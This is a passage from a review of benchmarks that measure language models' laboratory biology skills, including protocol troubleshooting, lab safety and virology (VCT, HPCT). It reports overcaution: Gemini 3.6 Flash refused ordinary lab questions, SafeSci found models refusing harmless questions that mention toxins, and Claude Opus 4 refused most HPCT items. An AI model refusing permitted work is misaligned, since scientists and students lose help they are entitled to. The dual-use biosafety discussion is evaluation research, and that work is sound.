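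Laurent and colleagues found that models did worse on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench in every category the two share, with accuracy 26% to 46% lower depending on the model. They attribute the fall to free-text answers and more realistic tasks. Because they changed the questions, the format and the source material together, the results don't show how much each change contributed. Laurent and colleagues also say that performance on these kinds of task had improved substantially since 2024, so the lower scores don't mean that models had become worse at biology.

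ProtocolQA2 still uses errors invented for the test. Accidental mistakes may be messier, with several small faults in the same protocol or an instruction so vague that two people would follow it differently. *LabCompiler* (2026) therefore uses both planted and natural errors. To plant errors, the designers replaced an ingredient or a setting, deleted an essential step, or made two distant steps contradict each other. The natural errors are mistakes that experts marked in protocols written by student teams in iGEM, a biology competition.

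A model taking the LabCompiler test has to repair the protocol without damaging the parts that were already right. Someone who follows a corrected protocol will also follow any new mistakes in it, and a test limited to identifying the original fault would miss them.

### Changes that scientists really made

Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) work at Benchling, which makes software for laboratory scientists. For *BenchBench-Protocol*, they compared published protocols with versions that scientists had modified on Benchling for their own experiments, and turned the differences into 149 tasks, so they didn't need to invent errors. Each task gives the model a published protocol and a question phrased as a scientist might ask it. At least two scientists with PhDs and three years of experience reviewed each task, and only highly rated tasks were kept.

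Only 29 of BenchBench-Protocol's tasks are mainly about troubleshooting. Others involve checking a plan for gaps, interpreting a result, or deciding what to record so that someone could repeat the experiment. The benchmark is therefore a broader test of laboratory reasoning than ProtocolQA or BioLP-bench, and its scores are not directly comparable with theirs.

The marking scheme gives partial credit. Each answer has several criteria, each with a weight $w$ for its importance, and a grader awards a mark $m$ of 0, 1 or 2 on each one. The overall score is

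$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum w\,m}{\sum 2w}$$

Suppose a scientist wants to double the 50-microlitre reaction to 100 microlitres. A hypothetical marking scheme might give a weight of 3 to doubling the buffer, 2 to doubling the other ingredients, and 1 to checking that the tube is large enough. An answer that gets the buffer right, mentions only some of the other ingredients and omits the tube check would earn marks of 2, 1 and 0. Its score would be (6 + 2 + 0) / 12, or 67%.

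Nine models attempted every task ten times, with access to the internet. The first column of results gives the average score, and the second gives the average if someone always picked the best of the ten answers:

| Model | Average score | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.1% | 57.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 45.7% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.3% | 52.7% |
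| Inkling | 39.4% | 54.1% |
| Grok 4.5 | 38.9% | 53.3% |
| GLM 5.2 | 36.9% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 34.1% | 47.6% |

The best-of-ten figures depend on someone recognising the best answer. An experienced scientist might often do this, but a novice who could do it reliably would need the model less. For a novice, the average is probably the better guide.

Some of the lower scores reflect problems other than a lack of biological knowledge. GLM 5.2 gave badly formatted answers in 12.1% of attempts, and Sivakumar and colleagues scored these as zero. If those attempts had scored as well as its other answers, its average would have been about 42%, moving it from eighth place to fifth. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1% of the requests, although they concerned ordinary laboratory work, and its refusals also scored zero.

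GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the nine models under test, graded the answers. As a check, Claude Opus 5 regraded 20 of the tasks, and the two graders agreed on 81.2% of marks. Claude Opus 5 gave every model a higher score than GPT-5.6 Terra had, with the largest increase for itself, from 55.0% to 65.6% on those tasks. It came first under both graders, so its lead doesn't depend on its own higher marks, though the exact percentages vary with the grader.

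Nobody has measured how human experts would score, so Claude Opus 5's 59.2% doesn't show whether it is better or worse than a working scientist. The designers also deliberately chose difficult tasks. Benchling's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* describes typical failures, such as treating a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it isn't, or missing a small change in physical technique that would ruin the experiment. People tend to learn to spot these problems by working at the bench.

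Contamination is harder to judge. The original protocols are public and the models could search for them, but they might not find the scientists' later changes. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) lists the tasks themselves as unreleased. Withholding them protects the test but limits outside checks.

Benchling tested newer models on a different benchmark in October 2026. Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench-Cloning*, set 65 tasks on molecular cloning, the routine work of assembling pieces of DNA. None of the systems had access to the wider internet. GPT-6 Astra scored 30.6%, and seven other systems scored between 8.6% and 22.2%.

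Strict grading helps explain these lower figures, which don't mean that the newer models are worse. In 50 of the tasks, a simulator runs the model's protocol and passes it only if it produces exactly the right DNA, so a nearly correct protocol scores nothing. In another task, 38 of 39 submissions correctly built four of the pieces of DNA the experiment needed, but all of them left out a fifth, a control, and none passed.

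### From troubleshooting scores to misuse

Shanghai AI Lab treats high scores on ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench as a sign of possible danger. Attackers would rely on many ordinary techniques, so a model that can explain why an experiment failed could replace some of the experience they lack. The report cites experts who expect such help to make a significant difference to novices, skilled individuals and small groups. Neither benchmark tests that prediction, because neither involves human participants.

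The lab also calculates a "safety score" from each model's average error rate on the two tests. The score is 45% for o4-mini, which got 54.9% of BioLP-bench and 35.2% of ProtocolQA wrong, and 86% for the much weaker Qwen-2.5-7B. A model's score therefore falls as it gets better at ordinary laboratory work, and a model that knew nothing about such work would be rated the safest.

The questions contain no sign of harmful intent and no harmful end product, so they cannot separate useful help from dangerous help. A student and an attacker could both ask why their reaction with 0.5 microlitres of buffer failed, and the right answer would be the same. Shanghai AI Lab itself says the critical factor is how and why people use these methods, rather than the methods themselves. It could not rule out that most of the models needed stronger safeguards in biology and chemistry, but said any firmer claim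 would require detailed work on specific threats.

A high score is relevant to misuse only if the model's skill carries over from ordinary protocols to dangerous ones. This is plausible because the two share techniques, such as buffer calculations. But the leading models' skill didn't carry over reliably even from ProtocolQA to BioLP-bench, which both use ordinary protocols. The user must also be able to act on the model's advice. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit for novices, despite the models' strong benchmark scores.

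The disagreement between the tests also makes a low score on one of them less reassuring. A developer who had run only BioLP-bench on DeepSeek-R1 would have seen a score of 20.9%, far below the experts, even though the model came within about two points of experts on ProtocolQA.

OpenAI's outside reviewers recommended that it stop using ProtocolQA in its risk thresholds, because the test only imperfectly covers the real risks of troubleshooting. OpenAI kept it, saying the test provided a unique safety signal and removing it would leave a major gap. OpenAI had also found that its models rarely refused these harmless questions, so the scores mostly reflect ability. In 2025 the company judged that gpt-oss-120b was below its "High" level of biological and chemical capability, even after further training meant to imitate what an attacker might do. By July 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System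 Card* (2026), it was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High and had added safeguards to match.

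## LabSafety Bench: working safely with dangerous material

A person can follow a correct protocol and still be injured. *Risks of AI scientists* gives the example of an AI system that carries out every step of a chemical experiment properly but produces a toxic gas. An experienced chemist would often foresee this, but a troubleshooting test would not show whether a model could, because those tests are about why an experiment failed.

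Safety tests measure whether a model can recognise such dangers and give advice that prevents injuries. In biology this subject is called biosafety, the practices that protect people and their surroundings from the material in a laboratory. Biosafety concerns accident risk, the chance of unintended harm, while misuse risk is the chance that someone uses biology to cause harm on purpose. Li and colleagues designed WMDP around misuse and mostly left out protective knowledge.

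### Multiple-choice questions and open scenarios

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) created the main public test of this knowledge, *LabSafety Bench*. They worried about an "illusion of understanding", in which a model's fluent answers lead researchers to trust it too much. A later version of the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to the trade magazine Lab Manager.

The benchmark covers scientific laboratories in general, including biological ones. Its first part has 765 multiple-choice questions, 133 of which include a picture. The questions follow the rules of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, helped draft them, and human experts checked them.

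The second part describes 404 realistic laboratory situations and asks 3,128 open-ended questions about them. In the Hazards Identification Test, a model must identify what could go wrong. In the Consequence Identification Test, it must predict the result of a given unsafe action.

Zhou and colleagues tested 19 models from around the end of 2024: eight proprietary models, seven language models that anyone could download, and four models that also process images. GPT-4o scored highest on the text-only multiple-choice questions, at about 86%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored about 84%. GPT-4o's lead is a little suspect because it helped write the questions, which may have made them easier for it.

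The open-ended scenarios were harder, and no model scored above 70% on hazard identification. Proprietary models tended to do better than downloadable ones on multiple choice, but the two groups' open-ended answers were about equally good. A developer who looked only at the multiple-choice results would have overestimated both how safe the best models' advice was and how much better it was than the downloadable models' advice.

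### A spilled bottle of disinfectant

Suppose a student knocks over a small bottle of 70% ethanol, a common laboratory disinfectant, while a gas burner is lit further along the bench. Nobody is hurt, and the student asks a model what to do. Ethanol gives off vapour that can catch fire at room temperature, so the burner matters more than the mess. A sensible order would be:

1. Warn the people nearby, and turn off the burner if it is possible to do so without reaching across the spill. Otherwise, leave and get help.
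2. Let the vapour clear.
3. Put on suitable gloves and eye protection.
4. Soak up the liquid and put the towels in a container for flammable waste.

Suppose the model replies that ethanol is a disinfectant and evaporates quickly, so the student can wipe it up with a paper towel and carry on. Both facts are true, but the student would then be holding an ethanol-soaked towel near a flame. Someone who already knew that the vapour can catch fire would notice that the reply doesn't mention it, but the student asked because they didn't know, and nothing in the reply gives them a reason to doubt it.

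Even an answer with all four steps could be dangerous if it dealt with the burner last. A marking scheme that only checked whether each step was present would give that answer full marks.

The format of the question matters here, as it did for the buffer error. Multiple-choice options would probably mention the burner, and a consequence question might say that the student wiped up the spill with the burner still lit. Either would give away the hazard. In a hazard identification question, the model would have to pick out the burner from several details in a description of the room. Real users' questions are more like this last format, except that they may not mention the burner at all, so a good adviser would ask about open flames.

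### Newer models in robot laboratories

Developers have since replaced the models that LabSafety Bench's published scores cover. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of newer ones, and it examined more than 30 models as possible controllers for laboratory robots. Cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists photographed a workbench, a sink and a fume hood (a ventilated enclosure for hazardous work). The researchers used these scenes to build 164 tasks and 1,439 multiple-choice questions, again based on OSHA's rules.

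Each task has one of four risk levels. The robot can carry out harmless tasks on its own and should check its work on low-risk ones. At the third level it should stop and alert a person, and at the fourth it should refuse.

In the open-answer part, a model lists the unsafe things it can see, explains what might happen, and writes a plan. Sun and colleagues compare its list with one made by human annotators using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items on both lists by the number of different items on either:

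$$J = \frac{|M \cap E|}{|M \cup E|}$$

Here $M$ is the model's list and $E$ is the annotators' list. In the ethanol example, the annotators might list the spill, the lit burner and the student's unprotected eyes. Suppose a model lists the spill, the unprotected eyes, a wet floor and an untidy shelf. The lists share two of the five distinct items, so the index is 40%. The model's precision, the share of its items that were right, is 2/4, or 50%. Its recall, the share of the annotators' items that it found, is 2/3, or 67%.

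GPT-5.2's results were similar, with an index of 36.8%, precision of 41.8% and recall of 70.4%. It found most of the dangers the annotators had listed but also named many they had not. Some of these may have been real dangers that the annotators missed, but a long list of minor warnings can also make a serious one easy to overlook. The index does not weight dangers by severity, so the imaginary model above would have scored the same if it had spotted the burner and missed the unprotected eyes.

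An overall safety score averages these measures with marks for the explanation, the plan, and the model's judgement of tasks in the top two risk levels. The last column below shows how often a model rated one of those high-risk tasks as safer than it was:

| | Multiple choice | Open-answer safety score | High-risk tasks underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 92.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
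| o3 | 78.5% | 48.5% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7% | 32.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.2% | 51.2% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7% | 28.6% |

The first two columns measure different things, so a lower score in the second does not by itself mean worse performance. However, the human score fell by less than five points between the two parts, while the score of each of these models fell by more than 20, which suggests that strict marking explains only part of the models' drop. The human advantage may be somewhat inflated, because the people had training in the field and may have known what kinds of answer the annotation scheme expected.

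The result for o3 is the most worrying. It had the best multiple-choice score of any model in the main comparison, yet it underestimated the risk of nearly half the high-risk tasks. Sun and colleagues conclude that models that reason at length before answering, such as o3, assess risk more reliably. Their figures only partly support this. On high-risk tasks, Gemini 3 Pro did better than GPT-4o, an older model that does not reason at length, but o3 did considerably worse than GPT-4o.

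Using an AI model as the judge also causes problems. GPT-4o scored GPT-5.2's plans at 86.6% for being workable and safe, close to the 88.4% it gave the human plans. But only 50.0% of GPT-5.2's plans matched the ones experts had written, compared with 85.4% of the human plans. Some of the mismatched plans may have been fine, since a task can have more than one safe solution. Sun and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the judge overlooking subtle safety violations. GPT-5.2 also helped generate the tasks and got the highest overall safety score, which raises the same doubt as GPT-4o's lead on LabSafety Bench.

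A model can score low on this test even if it has the safety knowledge, because it may misread the pictures. The models tended to overlook glassware and other transparent objects, and they did worse with blurrier pictures. A model that fails to see a beaker can't warn anyone about it, even if it would have given good advice had someone described the beaker in words. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the two models checked, also gave much less safe answers when Sun and colleagues removed the explicit safety rules from the instructions, and an ordinary user asking a quick question is unlikely to supply those rules.

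### Why accidents and misuse need different protections

*Safe-SDL*, a 2026 proposal for laboratories where software plans experiments and machines carry them out, uses poor results on safety benchmarks to argue for safeguards outside the model. It says these safeguards would be unnecessary if models reliably made safe decisions. That seems to concede too much. Even a model that is right 99% of the time would make about ten mistakes in 1,000 decisions, and a physical cut-off could stop some of them from hurting anyone.

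Safeguards also have gaps. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that a camera system that watches for danger can only help with dangers it detects, and that software limits on a robot's movements can't cover hazards the programmers left out.

These measures also do almost nothing about misuse. According to the same survey, a locked door on a machine cannot stop a model from giving out harmful information, since a person can follow the instructions without a robot. Protection against misuse depends on other decisions, such as which requests a model may answer, when a human should review a request, and which databases the model can access.

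The word "refusal" has two meanings in this area. In LABSHIELD, a model should refuse a high-risk task because carrying it out might injure someone in the room, and the person asking may just have made a mistake. In a misuse test, a model refuses because the person asking might want to hurt others. LabSafety Bench doesn't test either kind of refusal, and a model could be good at one and bad at the other.

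### What a safety score says about misuse

Safe-handling advice is weakly dual-use. Someone trying to make a weapon could injure or infect themselves before succeeding, and advice that kept them healthy would remove that obstacle. It might also let them work longer without an accident that drew attention. The same knowledge would protect a student or this person, so the benchmark score can't distinguish between the two uses.

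But the advice doesn't tell anyone how to make something dangerous, and much of it is in public rules and safety manuals that both students and attackers can read. Refusing to give it would still tend to hurt a student more, because a student with ethanol spreading across the bench has to act immediately, while an attacker has time to look it up in advance.

The case for answering questions about general precautions is much stronger than the case for refusing. Students, technicians and cleaners ask about gloves, spills and waste for ordinary reasons, and very few people ask because they are planning an attack. Accidents with biological material can also infect people outside the laboratory, so good advice protects them as well as the person who asked.

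Safety questions can be harder to separate from hazardous ones when they are more specific. Someone who asks how to adapt safety precautions for a particular dangerous agent outside a proper facility may partly be asking how to work with that agent at all. The safety wording doesn't make the rest of the request harmless, and a test of ordinary safety questions can't measure how a model would handle it.

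In *SafeSci*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish safety knowledge from risk by scoring them separately. Their benchmark has about 250,000 questions in seven fields, including 1,300 on safety in biology laboratories. A model should answer the knowledge questions accurately and refuse the risky ones. Among 24 models, accuracy on safety knowledge ranged from 32% for Grok 4.1 to 80% for Gemini 3 Pro. The share of risky requests that models handled safely ranged from 16% for Llama 4 to 65% for Grok 4. The knowledge scores cover topics from drug interactions to fire precautions, not laboratory safety alone.

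Zhu and colleagues argue that models should not refuse a question just because it mentions something toxic, and found that models made this mistake to varying degrees. (BioTIER also covers refusals of harmless biosafety questions.) Their working rule is that a model should answer if the information is already on public websites or in public datasets. This rule works well for a question about an ethanol spill, but it is too permissive for biology in general because, as Bostrom points out, picking out the few public facts that matter can itself help an attacker.

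*SafeSci* comes mostly from researchers at Shanghai AI Lab, whose 2025 risk report gave models a lower "safety score" the better they were at troubleshooting ordinary experiments. In *SafeSci*, models score higher when they know more about laboratory safety. Each approach suits its purpose, but a developer who tries to improve one score could worsen the other. Suppressing a model's knowledge of laboratory work to reduce misuse could also remove its knowledge of how to keep people safe, much as Zephyr-7B lost most of its knowledge of introductory virology. Running LabSafety Bench before and after unlearning would show how much safety knowledge a model had lost.

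## The Virology Capabilities Test: troubleshooting that normally needs experience

While ProtocolQA and LabSafety Bench cover laboratory work in general, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical problems in work with viruses, a narrower and more sensitive subject. SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics, released it with the Center for AI Safety in April 2025. In SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, a virologist recalls showing pictures of failed experiments to several colleagues, some with two years' experience and some with twenty, and discussing what to try next. VCT imitates these conversations with questions that describe an experiment, often with an image, and ask what went wrong or what to do next.

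ProtocolQA's designers planted errors in public protocols, and Epoch AI points out that a real attacker could look up the correct version. VCT's questions come from problems that virologists had in their own labs. People tend to share the solutions in lab meetings and hallway conversations and seldom write them down, so the published protocol may not help.

### From 500 questions to 322

SecureBio recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and they averaged nearly six years. Sixty-eight experts contributed more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, with writers and reviewers anonymous to each other. People without expertise in virology then tried the questions using web search, and SecureBio removed the ones they could answer. These checks left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

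The web-search check works like a crude control group in an uplift study. If a layperson can find an answer online, a model that gives the same answer adds little. But the check may also lower human scores more than model scores, because it removed questions that people found easy but not those that models found easy. This effect is probably smaller for virologists than for laypeople, but SecureBio's figures don't show how large it is.

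SecureBio also excluded general methods of molecular and cellular biology, so a model can't do well on VCT just by knowing the techniques that every biology laboratory uses. It left out a small amount of virology that it judged excessively hazardous, too. The remaining questions cover virology methods with dual-use potential and other closely related methods. VCT therefore tests knowledge closer to the dangerous kind than ProtocolQA does, but like WMDP-Bio it leaves out the most hazardous material.

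### All-or-nothing marking

Evaluators can ask for a written answer, but the recommended format is the multiple-response question. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, each question in the current version has four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

A harmless invented example shows how this works. A student grows baker's yeast on a plate, and a photograph shows smooth cream-coloured dots of yeast and one fuzzy green patch. The statements might be:

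1. The green patch is probably mould.
2. Spores from the air could have caused it.
3. The student could start a clean plate with yeast from a dot far from the patch.
4. The yeast has turned green because it is short of food.
5. Moving the plate somewhere warmer would get rid of the patch.

Suppose the answer key marks the first three of five statements as true. Someone who selects only the first two has judged four statements correctly but scores zero, the same as someone who selects only the last two and gets all five wrong.

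This rule makes guessing almost useless. Each statement is either true or false, so a person who guesses blindly on all five has a chance of

$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \frac{1}{32}$$

or about 3%, compared with 25% on a four-choice question. With ten statements the chance is 1 in 1,024.

The rule also punishes partial knowledge severely. If a test-taker judges each statement correctly with probability $p$, and mistakes on different statements are independent, the chance of full marks on five statements is $p^5$:

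| Chance of judging one statement correctly | Chance of full marks on five |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 74% | 22% |
| 85% | 44% |
| 91% | 62% |

Even formatting can lower a model's score. Some models copied a dollar sign from the answer template into their replies, which made the marking software treat clear answers as missing. Beam's developer removed the sign before marking so that the scores would not understate what those models knew.

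### Experts and models in 2025

Virologists specialise, and someone excellent at one set of methods may never have used another. SecureBio therefore built a tailored expert baseline by asking each virologist to name their areas of expertise and giving them a subset of questions from those areas. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) reports that none of them had helped write or review the questions they answered. They could use the internet, and they averaged 22.1%.

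OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. Each expert answered only part of it, so o3's score is not directly comparable with the experts' average. SecureBio also compared o3 with each expert on the questions that expert had answered, and o3 outperformed 94% of the experts. (AI Frontiers gives 95%, and counts 57 contributing experts, not 68.) Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and outperformed 81% of the experts. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% and outperformed 75%.

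Matching the questions in this way makes the comparison fairer, because a model can't outscore an expert just through shallow knowledge of every branch of virology. But a small subset gives a noisy estimate of one person's ability. A virologist whose long-run average is 22% could easily score from about 5% to 40% on 20 questions, so some rankings against individual experts depend on luck.

Gemini 1.5 Pro was the first model to beat the median expert. Google had released it in February 2024, 14 months before SecureBio published the test, so anyone deciding how to release models during those months had no VCT results to consult.

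### Scores in 2026

An early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which SecureBio tested in April 2026, scored 52.0% and outperformed every expert who had taken VCT, as Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done. A model can't rank any higher than that against human experts, so the ranking no longer separates the leading models, although their raw scores still can. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), compared with an expert baseline of 21.6% on SecureBio's current chart.

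SecureBio released a revised test, VCT-V2, in July 2026. It has 279 questions, 172 of them with images, and SecureBio describes it as more resistant to shortcuts, which had inflated scores on WMDP-Bio. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions of VCT, which suggests that shortcuts had not helped it much on the original. This evidence is indirect, though, because the two versions contain different questions, and easier questions in the new version could have offset the loss of shortcuts.

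Models that anyone can download are not far behind. Beam's developer gave the 107 text-only questions in VCT-V2 to 13 such models. GLM-5.2 came first with 56.4%, and Beam scored 52%, compared with 21.1% for experts. These results leave out the image questions, so they aren't directly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 61%.

A related test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), covers laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider especially open to misuse. The July 2026 release has 100 text-only questions in the same all-or-nothing format. SecureBio keeps the test private (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026, *2025 in Review*). A score of 31% beats the median expert on questions in that expert's own area. All 13 downloadable models scored higher, from 48.3% to 61%, and GPT-5.5 had scored 64.7% in April.

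Refusals complicate comparisons, especially on HPCT. SecureBio usually reports "refusal-corrected" scores, which count only the questions a model answered. Claude Opus 4 got a higher corrected score than GPT-5.5, but it refused more than 90% of the test. The questions it answered may have been untypical, perhaps because they looked less sensitive, so its higher score is weak evidence that it knows more. Beam's developer instead counts a refusal on VCT or HPCT as a wrong answer. This gives a score closer to what a user would get, at least if the evaluator left the usual safeguards on, but a corrected score is a better guide to what the model knows.

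SecureBio runs every model with the same settings and marking process, and publishes the results on a dashboard. Comparing models there is more reliable than comparing scores from different developers' reports.

### Whether models beat virologists

AI Frontiers reported the 2025 results as showing that "frontier models outperform human scientists in troubleshooting virology procedures". This accurately describes the VCT scores, and the margin has grown since, but it is easy to read too much into the claim.

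All-or-nothing marking makes the experts' score of 22.1% much lower than the share of individual statements they judged correctly. If every question had five statements and mistakes were independent, 22% would correspond to judging about 74% of statements correctly, and o3's 44% to about 85%. The real figures will differ, because questions vary in length and mistakes tend to cluster on the hardest ones. But a moderate difference in knowledge can double a score under this rule, so o3 did better than the experts without being twice as good at virology.

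The people who averaged 22.1% are working virologists. In a laboratory they can repeat an experiment, re-examine a sample or ask a colleague, but they could do none of these in the test. A small group of colleagues might be a fairer comparison for a model. On OpenAI's free-text version of ProtocolQA, the scientists' consensus scored well above the median individual. The published VCT baseline covers only individuals.

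AI Frontiers draws a different lesson from the low human scores, arguing that developers have begun to set their warning thresholds above the level of real virologists, who have enough skill to cause serious harm. Under such a threshold, a model could count as safe with a score that would be concerning in a person. This is a good argument against treating a low score as reassuring. The low human scores also weaken the case for treating a high score as proof of danger, because a test on which competent virologists score 22% evidently misses much of what makes them competent.

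### Answer keys and the limits of expert judgement

The answer key for each VCT question is the solution that a few virologists agreed was right. SecureBio therefore interprets the results as showing that individual experts were worse than expected at identifying the expert consensus, while the leading models were surprisingly good at it. It says this is because models have absorbed papers, online forums and patents from across the field, so their answers reflect a "wisdom of the crowd" that no single specialist has.

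The yeast question shows how this could happen. According to the answer key, yeast from a dot far from the mould could start a clean plate. A cautious microbiologist might reject that statement because mould spores can spread without leaving a visible mark, and would then score zero on the question. A model that had read hundreds of discussions of mouldy plates might know which opinion was more common. That knowledge is useful, since specialists are usually right about their own methods, but the score doesn't show whether the model understands the problem or has only learned what specialists tend to say about it.

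Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose 10% of the key's answers were wrong. A model that answered every question correctly would score 90%, while one that reproduced all the experts' errors would score 100%. That error rate would hardly matter for a test-taker who scored 22%, but for a model that scored 61%, up to 10 of the 39 points it lost could have been for correct answers. SecureBio has not published an error rate, but by 2025 it had noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key.

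Grading a model that knows more than the graders is hard because each way of settling a disagreement has a weakness:

- Fresh experts could compare the two answers without knowing which came from the model. They would catch careless mistakes in the key, but not mistaken beliefs that most of the field shares.
- Other models could vote on the answer. They learned from many of the same texts, though, so they may all be wrong together.
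- Someone could run the experiment. This would show whether a suggested fix works, but it is slow and expensive, and for the more sensitive methods the experiment would bring risks of its own.

BenchBench-Cloning can use a simulator in place of experts, but no comparable program can determine why the cells in a photograph look unhealthy. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, Cai says that tests beyond human expert performance will require new tools.

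### Questions a novice might not know to ask

VCT's questions use virologists' language and include the details needed to answer them. A novice might not know which details matter. The student with the mouldy plate could ask why "the yeast looks bad" without mentioning the green patch or attaching a photograph. Even an excellent model's reply could then only be a guess or a request for more information.

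SecureBio accepts that asking such detailed questions takes considerable expertise. It replies that tutorials, manuals and AI models can bring a beginner to the point where they get stuck, and that VCT covers the problems that virologists think people are most likely to fail at without experienced help. This is plausible for a determined beginner with plenty of time, but it assumes that the beginner notices the problem, describes it well and recognises good advice, none of which VCT tests. Cai calls the test "pretty limited" because it measures only single-turn conversations, in which the model answers once. In a longer conversation, a model might do better by asking for the missing photograph, or worse if a confused user misled it.

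The multiple-response format also gives models help that real users wouldn't get, because it supplies a list of possible explanations to judge. Someone with a failed experiment has to come up with those explanations first. Studies of novices working with models, on computers and at the bench, can show more directly how much these differences matter.

### How close VCT comes to measuring danger

SecureBio states that VCT "does not measure hazardousness per se". The test covers only standard methods that researchers use every day for beneficial work, but SecureBio regards the ability to give expert advice on them as dual-use. It recommends that public models withhold expert guidance on the methods most likely to lead to mass harm, and that legitimate researchers keep access.

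AI Frontiers goes much further and claims that public models with these skills increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude". It reasons that only a few hundred people have trained in the top virology programmes, while hundreds of millions can use a language model. This equates access to a model with a virologist's skills, a step VCT can't support because it involves no users. AI Frontiers itself says that a freely available model could not yet create and release a lethal virus for a user with no expertise.

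Epoch AI's position fits the evidence better. It considers VCT substantially more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench because VCT is difficult and aims to test tacit knowledge relevant to work with animal viruses. But like Li and colleagues on WMDP, it finds a low score reassuring and a high one ambiguous. It also remains sceptical of inferring uplift from such tests.

SecureBio's other tests do answer one narrower question, which is whether models know less about sensitive subjects than about routine ones. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) uses the same format as HPCT but covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs:

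| | MBCT (routine methods) | HPCT (pathogens of concern) |
|---|---|---|
| Score that beats the median expert | 33% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.2% | 64.7% |
| Beam | 48.5% | 61% |

The two tests seem about equally hard for experts, yet both models did better on the more sensitive one. The comparison is rough because different experts answered different subsets of the questions. Still, there is no sign in these scores that the models know less about subjects closer to misuse.

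The test doesn't measure whether that knowledge would change what an attacker could achieve. Mueller and Donoughe, who lead SecureBio and its AI team, call the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk "an open question".

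## ABC-Bench: multi-step laboratory tasks for AI agents

VCT gives a model one chance to answer a question that an expert has already framed, whereas an agent can look up a manual, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Question scores can therefore overstate or understate what a model can do as an agent. A model may know how a procedure works but fail to write a program that carries it out, or it may start with a wrong idea and correct it after a test fails.

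*Same Biology, Different Scores* compared pairs of tasks with the same scientific content. In each pair, only one task required code. Some models scored near the top without code and near the bottom with it. The evidence is preliminary because it comes from only two pairs, but it suggests that "ability in biology" is not a single quantity.

An agent's ability to check its own work matters more as a task gets longer. Suppose a task has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. Its chance of completing all ten is

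$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$$

If the agent also notices and fixes four out of five of its mistakes, its success rate on each step rises to 99%, and its chance of finishing rises to about 90%. A test with separate questions about each step would not measure this difference.

ABC-Bench (Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark) tests AI agents on whole laboratory tasks. Liu and colleagues presented an early version in 2025 and the full paper in 2026. Major AI developers use the benchmark to test models before release.

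### Design principles

To limit information hazards, Liu and colleagues built two of the three tasks around routine laboratory work: designing pieces of DNA that will fit together, and programming a robot to join them. Both skills are dual-use. The third task concerns screening DNA orders, and they left its prompt out of the paper for safety reasons.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the benchmark may still draw attention to risky abilities, one of the types of information hazard Bostrom describes. They judge that the benefits of systematic testing outweigh this risk.

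They also recommend choosing tasks that represent different steps on the same path to harm. A developer could then estimate whether a model would complete the whole path, which isn't possible from scores on unrelated tasks. But covering every step would also make the benchmark a better guide for an attacker.

A program should score what the agent produced wherever possible. Human grading is slow, and a model grader can be biased, as the regrading of BenchBench-Protocol suggested. Automatic scoring also makes it practical to run each model many times.

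### Programming a laboratory robot

In the robot task, an agent writes a program for Gibson assembly, a standard method of joining pieces of DNA whose ends overlap. The program controls an OpenTrons OT-2, a fairly cheap robot that moves small, measured amounts of liquid between wells, the tiny cups in a laboratory plate.

The prompt describes the robot's equipment, the contents of each well and the concentration of the DNA. The agent also gets the manual for a commercial assembly kit, a web search tool, a place to run code, and the manufacturer's simulator, which runs programs without a real robot. The agent has to work out the volumes itself.

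Suppose an invented kit calls for 100 nanograms of a DNA fragment, and the well contains 25 nanograms per microlitre. The program should transfer

$$\frac{100}{25} = 4 \text{ microlitres}$$

If the program uses the wrong name for a plate, the simulator stops with an error message, and the agent can correct the name. If the program transfers 8 microlitres instead of 4, the simulator will probably run it without an error, because a robot can move either volume. An automatic grader therefore checks that the program loads the right equipment, transfers the right volumes of the right liquids, and keeps the mixture at the right temperature for the right time. Each criterion earns partial credit, and a score of 1 means that the program met them all.

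A grader like this has to accept every sound solution. In the invented example, a program might dilute the DNA first and then transfer a larger volume, and a rule that accepted only 4 microlitres would wrongly reject it. *AEGIS* (2026), which checks OpenTrons programs, instead uses 22 written rules about particular laboratory procedures, and a language model works out how to check each rule in the code. This may handle unusual solutions better, but the model doing the checking could again make mistakes.

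### Models and experts

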